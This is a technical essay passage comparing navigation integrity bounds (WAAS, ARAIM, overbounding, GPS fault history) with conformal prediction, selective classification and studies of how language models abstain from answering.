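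The sizes of the errors are more informative than a count of failures. Pullen and colleagues compared the largest vertical error in each quarter with the protection level at that moment. On average, the protection level was 5.4 times the error. WAAS sets its vertical protection level at 5.33 standard deviations of its assumed error distribution. If real errors had followed that distribution, the largest of a million or more independent errors in a quarter would have been around 5 standard deviations, and the ratio would have been close to 1. The assumed distribution was evidently several times too wide for the errors that occurred. Much of the extra width is deliberate, because the bounds have to cover the worst foreseeable conditions.

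The same pattern appears in the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025. The largest vertical error while vertical guidance was usable was 11.13 metres, at Iqaluit in northern Canada on 3 December, when the ionosphere was disturbed. The protection level was then about 45 metres, which was too high for an LPV-200 approach, but aircraft could still use the position for a less demanding approach with a 50-metre limit. Across all stations, no vertical error exceeded 32% of its protection level.

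This caution reduces availability. In Mexico City, the largest vertical error was 4.5 metres while the protection level was below 50 metres, but LPV-200 was available only 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% in Atlanta. The difference comes from the protection level, which stayed below 22 metres 99% of the time in Atlanta and below 54 metres 99% of the time in Mexico City.

### Overbounding ordinary errors

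Engineers can support a very small probability more easily by calculating it from larger ones. In the earlier example with three readings, the risk of 10⁻⁷ combined a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ per reading with a probability of at most 0.0033 that a fault would cause a large undetected error. About 300,000 trials without a failure would support the fault probability, and about 900 would support the probability of a large undetected error given a fault.

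The risk from noise alone has no fault probability to reduce it, so the noise model has to hold at 10⁻⁷ by itself. Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution that far out. Engineers therefore use an overbound, a simple distribution that is at least as pessimistic as the real one in the tails. Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, give the usual definition. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the real error is at most *x*, and *H*(*x*) the same probability for the overbound. Then

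*H*(*x*) ≥ *F*(*x*) for every *x* below zero, and *H*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x*) for every *x* above zero.

At any distance from zero, on either side, the overbound must have at least as much probability further out as the real distribution.

The position error is a weighted sum of the satellites' errors, so the property must still hold when errors are added. Checking each satellite only at the required probability doesn't ensure this. Suppose an error is always either +2.5 or −2.5 metres, with equal chances. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre exceeds 2.58 metres in size only 1% of the time, and the real error never does, so the normal distribution looks safe at the 1% level. For the sum of two such independent errors, the normal model gives a 1% limit of 3.64 metres, but the real sum is +5 or −5 metres half the time. The normal distribution fails the full definition, because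 half the real errors are at −2.5 metres and it has only 0.6% of its probability at or below that point.

Overbounding does survive addition if the errors are independent and if both the errors and their overbounds are symmetric about zero, with a single peak there. The proof replaces one error at a time. Let *X* and *Y* be two errors, *f* the probability density of *X*, and *O* an overbound of *Y*, with *F* and *H* now belonging to *Y* and *O*. For any value *z*,

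P(*X* + *O* ≤ *z*) − P(*X* + *Y* ≤ *z*) = ∫ [*f*(*z* + *u*) − *f*(*z* − *u*)] × [*H*(−*u*) − *F*(−*u*)] d*u*,

where *u* runs from zero to infinity. The second bracket is never negative, by the definition of an overbound. If *z* is negative, *z* + *u* is closer to zero than *z* − *u* is, so the density of *X* is at least as high there and the first bracket is never negative either. Replacing *Y* with its overbound can therefore only add probability to the left tail of the sum. Symmetry gives the same result on the right, and the same argument then replaces *X*. With normal overbounds, the receiver can combine the satellites' standard deviations in the ordinary way and get a valid bound on the position error.

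Real errors often have a small constant bias, which breaks the symmetry. Paired overbounding handles this with two distributions, one shifted left and one shifted right, with the real one between them. It doesn't require the real errors to be symmetric or to have a single peak, but the biases can add a lot to the final bound. Random errors partly cancel when they are combined, while biases must be added in full because they might all have the same sign. Ten errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a bias of up to 0.75 metres, add up to a total error with a standard deviation of 3.2 metres and a bias of up to 7.5 metres.

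Both versions still require independence. Pullen and colleagues warn that this rarely holds in practice, since satellites and ground receivers are built alike and may share a weakness.

### The objection to normal tails

Pullen and colleagues also call it "perilous" to extrapolate from data to 10⁻⁷ with a normal distribution, which almost never applies at such small probabilities. A normal distribution has very thin tails, so an error with heavier tails will exceed any normal overbound far enough out. Trilles and colleagues explain that engineers require the overbound to hold only up to a limit set beyond the probability that matters. But the data may not reach that far. Three years of readings at five-minute intervals come to about 315,000, enough to show the tail down to roughly 3 in a million, so its shape from there to 10⁻⁷ is an assumption.

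Heavy tails also make normal overbounds very wide. In *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), Yan, Jin and colleagues compared the orbits and clock corrections that satellites broadcast from 2020 to 2022 with more precise values calculated afterwards. For one Galileo satellite, most errors were within 2 metres, but the largest was 26 metres. To cover even one error of that size in 315,000 readings, a normal overbound needs a standard deviation of about 5.8 metres. Joerger and Pervan assumed 0.96 metres for Galileo in their 2016 study.

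Yan, Jin and colleagues replaced the single normal distribution with a combination of two, a narrow one for the centre and a wide one for the tails, so a few large errors widen only the tails. Their "jackknife" test leaves out a satellite and compares its measurement with the value predicted from the others. They prove that the test monitors faults as well as solution separation does. The test also works with error distributions of any known shape.

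They simulated receivers at 288 places around the world, every ten minutes for a day, with satellite errors drawn from the measured distributions. The table gives the share of cases in which the vertical protection level was within the 35-metre limit:

| Overbound | GPS only | GPS and Galileo |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 86% | about 54% |
| Two-part | about 95% | over 92% |

With normal overbounds, adding Galileo as a second constellation made the service much less available. A receiver would have done better to ignore Galileo, but doing so would defeat much of the purpose of ARAIM.

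This is a good reply to the complaint that overbounds are wasteful, but it only partly answers the complaint about extrapolation. The wide curve comes from the same three years of data, and its shape at 10⁻⁷ is still an assumption. The simulation can't confirm that assumption, because 41,472 cases without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 7 in 100,000, which is far above one in ten million.

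The size of the gain also depends on what counts as an ordinary error. Yan, Jin and colleagues count the 26-metre error as normal. If engineers treated it as a fault, they could use a narrower overbound but would have to assume a higher fault probability.

The method is also not ready for use on an approach. With both constellations, only 3.7% of the Earth had LPV-200 vertical guidance at least 99.5% of the time. The median calculation took 60 seconds on a laptop, ten times the permitted time to alert. Solution separation with the same two-part overbounds took 63 seconds, so most of the delay comes from combining non-normal errors across many possible faults.

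### Where fault probabilities come from

ARAIM uses two kinds of fault probability. One covers faults that affect satellites separately, such as a failing clock. The other covers faults that affect several satellites in a constellation at once, usually because of an error on the ground. Typical values in simulations are 10⁻⁵ for each satellite and 10⁻⁴ for each constellation.

Service history can support the satellite figure. The FAA's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010) puts the historical rate at about three major faults a year for the whole of GPS. Thirty satellites accumulate about 263,000 satellite-hours in a year, so the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ faults per satellite-hour. The probability that a satellite is faulty at a given moment is this rate multiplied by how long a fault lasts, so it doubles if operators take two hours to remove a fault instead of one.

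The record for a whole constellation grows far more slowly, because there is only one to observe. FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* covers GPS from 2008 and Galileo from 2020, both up to June 2023. Even a fault-free Galileo record over those three and a half years would support an upper limit on the fault rate of only about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 3,400 years without a fault.

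*Advanced RAIM*, the textbook chapter, reports two such faults in GLONASS, the Russian constellation. In one, operators changed the clock reference one satellite at a time, so some satellites were still on the old reference while others were on the new one. GPS had a related problem between 28 May and 2 June 2002, when a wrong ionospheric correction gave single-frequency users range errors of up to 16 metres on several satellites.

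Past performance is also a poor guide if an operator launches new satellites or changes its software. *Advanced RAIM* therefore requires operators to publish commitments that limit how often faults begin and how long they last, and that bound the errors and signal distortions that occur without a fault. Operators are unlikely to accept liability for breaking these commitments, according to the chapter, so aviation authorities have to judge whether to trust the commitments.

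The GPS record for 2023 is a useful test of that trust. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2023* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) found that GPS met every commitment examined except the one on satellite fault probability. It documents integrity faults on 25 January and 10 July, both on satellite SVN 63. A fault probability of 10⁻⁵ allows a constellation of 32 satellites about 2.8 hours of faults a year in total.

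SVN 63 was also the satellite that Yan, Jin and colleagues chose to illustrate heavy-tailed GPS errors from the preceding three years. Two faults are limited evidence, but they suggest that some satellites are more fault-prone than others. If so, a single probability for all satellites would be too low for the worst ones. Still, a modest breach of the commitment wouldn't make the protection level worthless. In the three-reading example, a tenfold increase in every fault probability raised the protection level by only about 13%.

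### The timing fault of January 2016

One well-documented GPS fault began when operators retired a satellite launched in 1990. Chronos' *26 January 2016 GPS Event*, a case study by a company that supports timing equipment, records that the operators marked the satellite, SVN 23, as unusable at 15:36 UTC on 25 January 2016 and decommissioned it at 22:00. American officials confirmed to the press that its removal triggered a software bug. Other satellites then broadcast a wrong value for the offset between GPS time and UTC, the international time standard.

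Metsähovi Radio Observatory in Finland was the first to notice the fault, according to iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly*. Its atomic clock disagreed with GPS by 13 microseconds, and observatories in Britain and Australia confirmed the discrepancy. RNT Foundation's *15 of 31 GPS Satellites Had Errors* (2016) quotes an estimate by John Lavrakas, the president of a research company, that the fault affected 15 of the 31 satellites and lasted about 14 hours. Users anywhere on Earth would have had one to six of the affected satellites in view.

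The error, more precisely 13.7 microseconds, was in the UTC offset, which receivers use to display the time, not to calculate distances. *2016 UTC offset anomaly impact*, a paper on the US government's GPS website, concludes that the fault had no effect on positioning. The same error in the satellites' own clock corrections would have made the measured distances wrong by about 4.1 kilometres, which is how far light travels in that time. The paper also points out that the bad data violated the published signal specification, so a receiver could have recognized and rejected them.

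If satellites failed independently with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each, a given set of 15 would fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁷⁵. But a single bug on the ground affected all 15, so ARAIM needs a separate probability for constellation-wide faults.

### Getting the numbers to the receiver

Classic RAIM has its assumptions about GPS built in. In ARAIM, a ground system can update these assumptions through an integrity support message, according to the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report*. The message contains a fault probability, a pessimistic standard deviation for clock and orbit errors, and a maximum bias for each satellite, as well as the probability of a shared fault for each constellation.

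Analysts on the ground derive the numbers by offline monitoring. They compare broadcast orbits and clocks with precise values calculated later, and look for faults or for errors larger than the model allows. This can take time because the receiver's own consistency check is responsible for catching faults in progress. But the analysts must notice when a constellation has become less reliable, and raise its fault probabilities or widen its error model before the old figures become dangerously optimistic.

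Gerhard Berz, who leads the group drafting ICAO's ARAIM standards, presented the project's status at a workshop in Lima in September 2026. His slides, also titled *Advanced RAIM*, describe plans for monthly updates to the message and a first horizontal service in "ca. 2026". That service can start before any satellite broadcasts the message, using default parameters based on the operators' commitments in ICAO's standards. The United States and the European Union are still developing the message for GPS and Galileo, and standards bodies and manufacturers are still developing the receivers. As of April, the FAA's tasks included reviewing proposed changes to GPS documents for ARAIM messages (FAA, 2026). ESA plans for every Galileo satellite to broadcast the parameters for the whole constellation.

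Vertical guidance, the main reason for developing ARAIM, is due in about 2030. Berz expects it to need the broadcast message, possibly with more frequent updates. Until then, the developers intend to record how well the horizontal service would have performed vertically, to build some history before any pilot relies on ARAIM to descend.

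## What do conformal prediction and selective answering guarantee?

Conformal prediction and selective answering both use a model's results on labelled examples to give a guarantee about new cases. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and limits how often the set misses the true one. Selective answering returns one answer or none, and limits the error rate among the answers it gives. Both assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, but neither needs the error distributions and fault probabilities that a navigation receiver relies on.

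### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. This method starts with a trained model and a calibration set of *n* labelled examples held out from training.

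1. Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that is high when the answer *y* fits the question *x* badly. For a classifier, this could be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to *y*.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration example.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q̂*.
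4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is at most *q̂*.

Suppose a classifier names the animal in a photograph, the calibration set has 99 photographs, and α is 0.1. The rank is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so *q̂* is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every animal the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives fox 0.7, dog 0.25 and cat 0.05, the set is {fox, dog}. If it gives fox 0.95, the set is {fox}.

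The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. The true answer is in the set exactly when its score is at most *q̂*. Put the new score together with the 99 calibration scores, and suppose that no two are equal. Because the 100 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most *q̂* when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. In general,

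P(true answer is in the set) = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(*n* + 1), so the set coverage is close to the target as well as above it.

This proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the scores were random numbers, the set would still contain the true answer about 90% of the time, but only because it would include about 90% of all possible answers. Better scores make the sets smaller and therefore more useful.

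The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. For a given set of 99 photographs, the coverage on future photographs is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution across calibration sets, a beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. With 99 examples, about 6% of calibration sets would give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

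The guarantee applies to one new case at a time. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that if *m* new cases share a large calibration set, the probability that all *m* prediction sets contain the true answer is close to (1 − α)ᵐ. For ten cases with 90% coverage each, that is about 35%.

### The same formula at one in ten million

The rank in step 3 can't be higher than *n*, because there are only *n* scores. This requires α ≥ 1/(*n* + 1), or *n* ≥ 1/α − 1. At the navigation figure of α = 10⁻⁷, the calibration set must have at least 9,999,999 examples. With fewer, the procedure sets *q̂* to infinity and keeps every possible answer. The prediction set is then certain to contain the truth, but it is as useless as an infinite protection level.

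With exactly 9,999,999 examples, *q̂* is the highest score, so one very odd example can determine the size of every future set. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. When *q̂* is the highest of *n* scores, the true miss rate exceeds *p* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for failure-free trials. For *p* = 10⁻⁷, this probability is 37% with ten million examples and 5% with about 30 million.

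Conformal prediction does not use fault probabilities or assumptions about the tails of the error distribution, so all the evidence has to come from labeled examples. This matters little at an error rate of 10% or 1%, but a rate of one in ten million would require ten million correctly labeled cases.

### Conformal risk control

Some tasks need a measure of error other than whether the output missed the true answer. A model that marks tumours in a scan, for example, can find most of a tumour but miss its edge. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any loss, or measure of error, that has an upper limit and never increases as the output becomes more cautious.

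Let λ be a setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises, *L*ᵢ(λ) the loss on calibration example *i*, and *B* the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The proof resembles the one for set coverage. Someone who knew the new case's loss could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases at or below α. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would be at most α. Since nobody knows that loss, the formula uses *B*, the largest it could be. This can only raise λ, which never increases the loss.

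If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the formula allows at most 9 misses, which again puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score.

The researchers tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, and defined the loss as the fraction of polyp pixels the model missed. They calibrated the method on 1,000 images, tested it on 781, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, below the 10% limit.

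Conformal risk control also works for a model that can abstain. Let λ be the confidence the model needs before it answers, and let the loss be 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising λ only turns answers into abstentions, so the loss never increases. The method therefore limits the probability that the model answers and is wrong.

It does not limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, because raising the confidence threshold can increase that rate. Suppose a model gives ten answers and only the most confident one is wrong. The selective risk is 10%, but it rises to 20% if a stricter threshold keeps only the five most confident answers. The same paper proves that when a loss can increase in this way, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

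The paper's general repair is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter setting. This restores the guarantee but doesn't help with selective risk. Selective risk is at or below α when the average score is at or below zero, with a wrong answer scored as 1 − α, a right answer as −α and an abstention as 0. At a strict enough threshold, every right answer turns into an abstention, so the repair replaces each −α with 0. Right answers then no longer offset the wrong ones or the added *B*, so the model would never answer.

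Newer papers study less wasteful repairs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the repair above with one that adjusts the average loss instead of each individual loss. The second repair gives a lower estimate of the risk, but Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved its guarantee only for calibration sets that grow without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two parts and shows that the guarantee needs only a form of stability. Roughly, a threshold chosen without the new case must do about as well as one chosen with it. A loss that never increases ensures this, but other losses can also meet the condition.

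### From Chow's rule to a guaranteed selective risk

Researchers were studying classifiers that can abstain long before conformal prediction existed. C. K. Chow wrote about them in 1957, in work on machines that read printed characters, and his 1970 paper gave the reject rule that now carries his name. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs *c*. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The model should therefore answer when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or

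*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

If an abstention is a twentieth as bad as a mistake, the model should answer only when its answer is at least 95% likely to be correct. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the same kind of rule for modern classifiers, with a threshold on the highest class probability that depends on the penalty for abstaining.

When the probabilities are correct, Chow's rule minimizes the expected cost and keeps the chance of error at or below *c* for every question it answers. But a neural network's stated probabilities may be wrong, and then neither guarantee holds. The costs can also be hard to specify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to a driver. Its method lets the user choose an acceptable selective risk instead of specifying costs, and it uses the network's probabilities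 only to rank the questions.

Their method begins with *m* labelled examples, sorted by the network's confidence. It tries a threshold in the middle, so that the network answers the more confident half, and counts the errors among those answers. If *k* of *a* answers are wrong, the method solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*a*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵃ⁻ʲ = δ′

for *b*. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *a* answers if the true error rate is *b*. The solution is therefore an upper limit on the selective risk, and it fails with probability at most δ′. With 4 errors in 1,000 answers, for example, *b* is 1% when δ′ is about 2.9%.

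If *b* is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold so that the network answers more. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 examples take 13 steps. The method divides the total allowed failure probability, δ, equally among the steps. Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001. With that δ, the method could guarantee a selective risk of 1% only if the network answered at least 943 of the 5,000 examples, even if it made no mistakes. For a selective risk of 10⁻⁷ at the same confidence, the network would need to answer about 100 million examples without a mistake.

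They tried the method on three standard collections of images. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 and ImageNet has 1,000. The table gives the share of test images that the network answered:

| Guaranteed selective risk | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |

The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered all of them. With a guaranteed error limit of 1%, it answered 79% of the images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Across all 38 combinations of network, task and target error rate, the error on the test images never exceeded the computed limit. A more accurate network than these 2017 ones would answer more images under the same guarantee.

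However, the proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, when the search actually chooses each one based on the results of previous steps on the same examples. This makes the stated failure probability somewhat uncertain, though the experiments show no sign of a problem.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Learn then Test*, which can also control losses that rise and fall as the threshold changes. They list the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit α, and they accept the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

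The test for selective risk uses the same binomial calculation. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of 4 or fewer errors in 1,000 answers would be 2.9%. A user who accepts a failure probability δ of 5% could approve this threshold if it were the only candidate. With 100 candidates, some might pass by luck. One remedy is to divide δ by 100, but that lowers the limit to 0.05%, and this threshold would fail.

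A better remedy is usually to test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Every test can then use the full δ, because the procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In an ImageNet example with a 15% limit on selective risk, the researchers left out thresholds at which the model answered fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images, because with so few answers even a good threshold could fail and end the sequence at once.

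The guarantee is that the chosen threshold has a risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the risk is at most α on average, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose risk is above α. The extra confidence means the system answers fewer questions, because a threshold passes only if its observed error rate is well below α.

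*Learn then Test* can also control several risks at once. In one experiment, an image classifier either rejected an image as unlike its usual inputs or returned a set of labels. The limits were 5% for rejecting ordinary images and 1% for sets that missed the true label. The system also rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection, but the guarantee doesn't cover that result, which was measured on only one kind of unusual image.

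### Wrong without a warning, or wrong given an answer

Suppose a model receives 10,000 questions, answers 4,000 and gets 40 of those wrong. It gave a wrong answer without a warning to 40 of the 10,000 questions, or 0.4%. Its selective risk is 40 out of 4,000, or 1%. The two measures are related by

P(answered and wrong) = answer rate × selective risk,

which here is 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%. Integrity risk in navigation is a probability of the first kind. Conformal risk control, with the loss described earlier, bounds the same kind of event. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the selective risk.

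A model can satisfy a limit on the first measure by hardly ever answering. All three of these models meet a limit of 0.4% on 10,000 questions:

| Answered | Wrong | Answered and wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 400 | 40 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.4% | 100% |

The last model is wrong every time it answers, but it passes because the probability of answering wrongly can't exceed the probability of answering. In navigation, the availability requirement rules out such a model. Even at the 87.5% availability recorded in Mexico City, the error rate when the system answers would be only 1.14 times the rate of wrong answers over all cases. Question-answering models have no such requirement, and at an answer rate of 40% the ratio is 2.5.

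A regulator who wants to limit the total number of people harmed would look at wrong answers as a share of all questions. Someone who has just received an answer needs the selective risk, because they want to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, pointing out that a user can see whether the model has answered.

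Their own bound on the selective risk is less convincing because one of its factors is the model's overall accuracy, which they treat as exactly equal to the share of calibration questions answered correctly. A model that happened to answer all 100 calibration questions correctly would count as 100% accurate, although its true accuracy could easily be 98%. The binomial limit allows for this kind of luck. For the model with 40 errors in 4,000 answers, at a threshold fixed in advance, it gives a selective risk of at most about 1.3% with 95% confidence.

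The answer rate still matters, since a model can keep its selective risk low by answering only a few very easy questions.

### Acting on small sets

A conformal set can serve as a signal to abstain. If the set contains one answer, the user acts on it, and if it contains several, the user asks an expert. Even with 90% set coverage, the single answers can be less than 90% accurate, because the 90% is an average over all the sets and large sets more easily include the correct answer.

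The effect is clearest with two possible labels, such as "disease" and "no disease". A set with both labels is always right, and an empty set is always wrong. If ε is the overall miss rate, the error rate among the single-label sets must be

(ε − P(empty set)) / P(single-label set).

Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 patients have a miss rate of 10% and none are empty. If 800 sets contain both labels, those sets can't be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the 200 single-label sets. A doctor who acted only on the single-label sets would be wrong half the time, even though the set coverage was exactly 90%.

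*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives this error rate for a classifier that answers only when its set has one label. The formula depends on the proportions of empty and single-label sets, which a user can't know in advance but can estimate by counting set sizes, without the true labels. The formula doesn't work with more than two labels, because a set of several labels can then also exclude the true one.

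Users can measure coverage separately for sets of different sizes, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) show in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that the miss rate varies with the classifier's confidence, and they design their method to protect against confident mistakes. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims instead to produce more sets with exactly one label. It often reduces the share of other sets by about a fifth, while increasing the average set size only slightly. Users can then act more often, but the guarantee still applies to the average over all sets.

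With open-ended questions, a prediction set can be so large that it includes every possible answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, draw several answers from a language model and add a special label meaning "everything else". A set with this label always contains the true answer but rules nothing out. If the sampled answers include the true one for only 70% of questions, at least 20% of the sets must include "everything else" to reach a coverage target of 90%.

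A pilot also acts only when a bound is small enough. But the basic protection level doesn't depend on the readings, and the required probability applies to each arrangement of satellites separately. So if the error model is right, the bound is no more likely to fail when it is small. A conformal set doesn't have this guarantee, because its size depends on the model's output for that question and its coverage is an average over questions.

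Someone who plans to act only on single-answer sets can treat every other set as an abstention and calibrate with *Learn then Test* to limit the error rate among the single answers.

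## How well do language models decline to answer?

Language models can avoid some errors by abstaining, but they also decline many questions they would have answered correctly, and they give some wrong answers with no sign of doubt. On one set of short factual questions, small models had to leave roughly a quarter to three quarters of the questions unanswered to keep their error rate below 5%. The most accurate model on a leading independent test in late 2026 still gets about 13% of its answers wrong.

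### Signals of confidence

To decide when to abstain, a system needs a score that tends to be worse for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers mostly use four kinds of score for language models.

The cheapest is token probability. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for each token. Perplexity combines these probabilities for an answer of *N* tokens:

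perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ₜ).

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.36, and the lowest possible value is 1. Perplexity reflects doubt about wording as well as doubt about facts. If "Paris" and "The city is Paris" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 0.5, although both are correct.

Stated confidence comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true and reading off the probability of "true".

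Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The system samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*, where *pⱼ* is the share of answers with meaning *j*. If seven of ten samples give the year 1912, two give 1913 and one gives 1915, the entropy is about 0.80. If all ten give 1912, it is zero.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a question. Researchers must train the probe on questions labelled by whether the model's answer was right.

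A common measure of such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen right one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. In tests by Xu and colleagues on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, the average AUROC over six sets of questions was 0.66 for perplexity, 0.63 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for stated confidence. Larger models may judge their own answers better. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

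Semantic entropy did worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its AUROC there was 0.44, so wrong answers looked slightly safer than right ones, as one would expect if the model kept repeating the same popular falsehood.

### When every sample is wrong

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied this failure in four models with three to eight billion parameters. They compared semantic entropy with a probe that reads the activations for the question and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The AUROCs on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, were:

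| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither entropy nor the probe is better for every model. With Qwen, many questions had an entropy close to zero, and these included both right and wrong answers. The probe gave these questions a range of scores, and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

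Semantic entropy can have a good AUROC and still have this problem. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 60 of those wrong. Even the strictest threshold can't separate the 60 from the other 240, so the system must either answer all 300, with a selective risk of 20%, or answer nothing. A user who wants a selective risk of 5% can't get it from semantic entropy.

Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral on BioASQ, a biomedical question set. With entropy-based scores alone, the system could not reduce its selective risk to 15% while answering a meaningful share of the questions. When they tuned the threshold for a stricter target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Combining entropy with the probe lowered the floor and kept error rates closer to the targets.

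The combined score usually beat either signal alone, but it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest medical questions, where the models were least accurate. The tests covered only short answers, and larger models may fail in other ways.

### Unanswerable questions

Some questions have no correct answer to find. They may ask about the future, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025 to test whether models decline such questions. Their main finding is that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fail on them too. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites AbstentionBench and two similar benchmarks as evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem.

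Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. Before writing its first token, a model scores every token it could write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know". This margin is positive when the model is about to answer. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one.

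The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models computed information about whether a question could be answered, but often answered unanswerable questions anyway.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each model component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Components favored answering if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open. In the median model, only about 5% of components belonged to either group. Those favoring answering tended to act in earlier layers, while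 those favoring abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the margin.

Strengthening either group of components mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. When the researchers amplified the abstention components by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32% to 42%.

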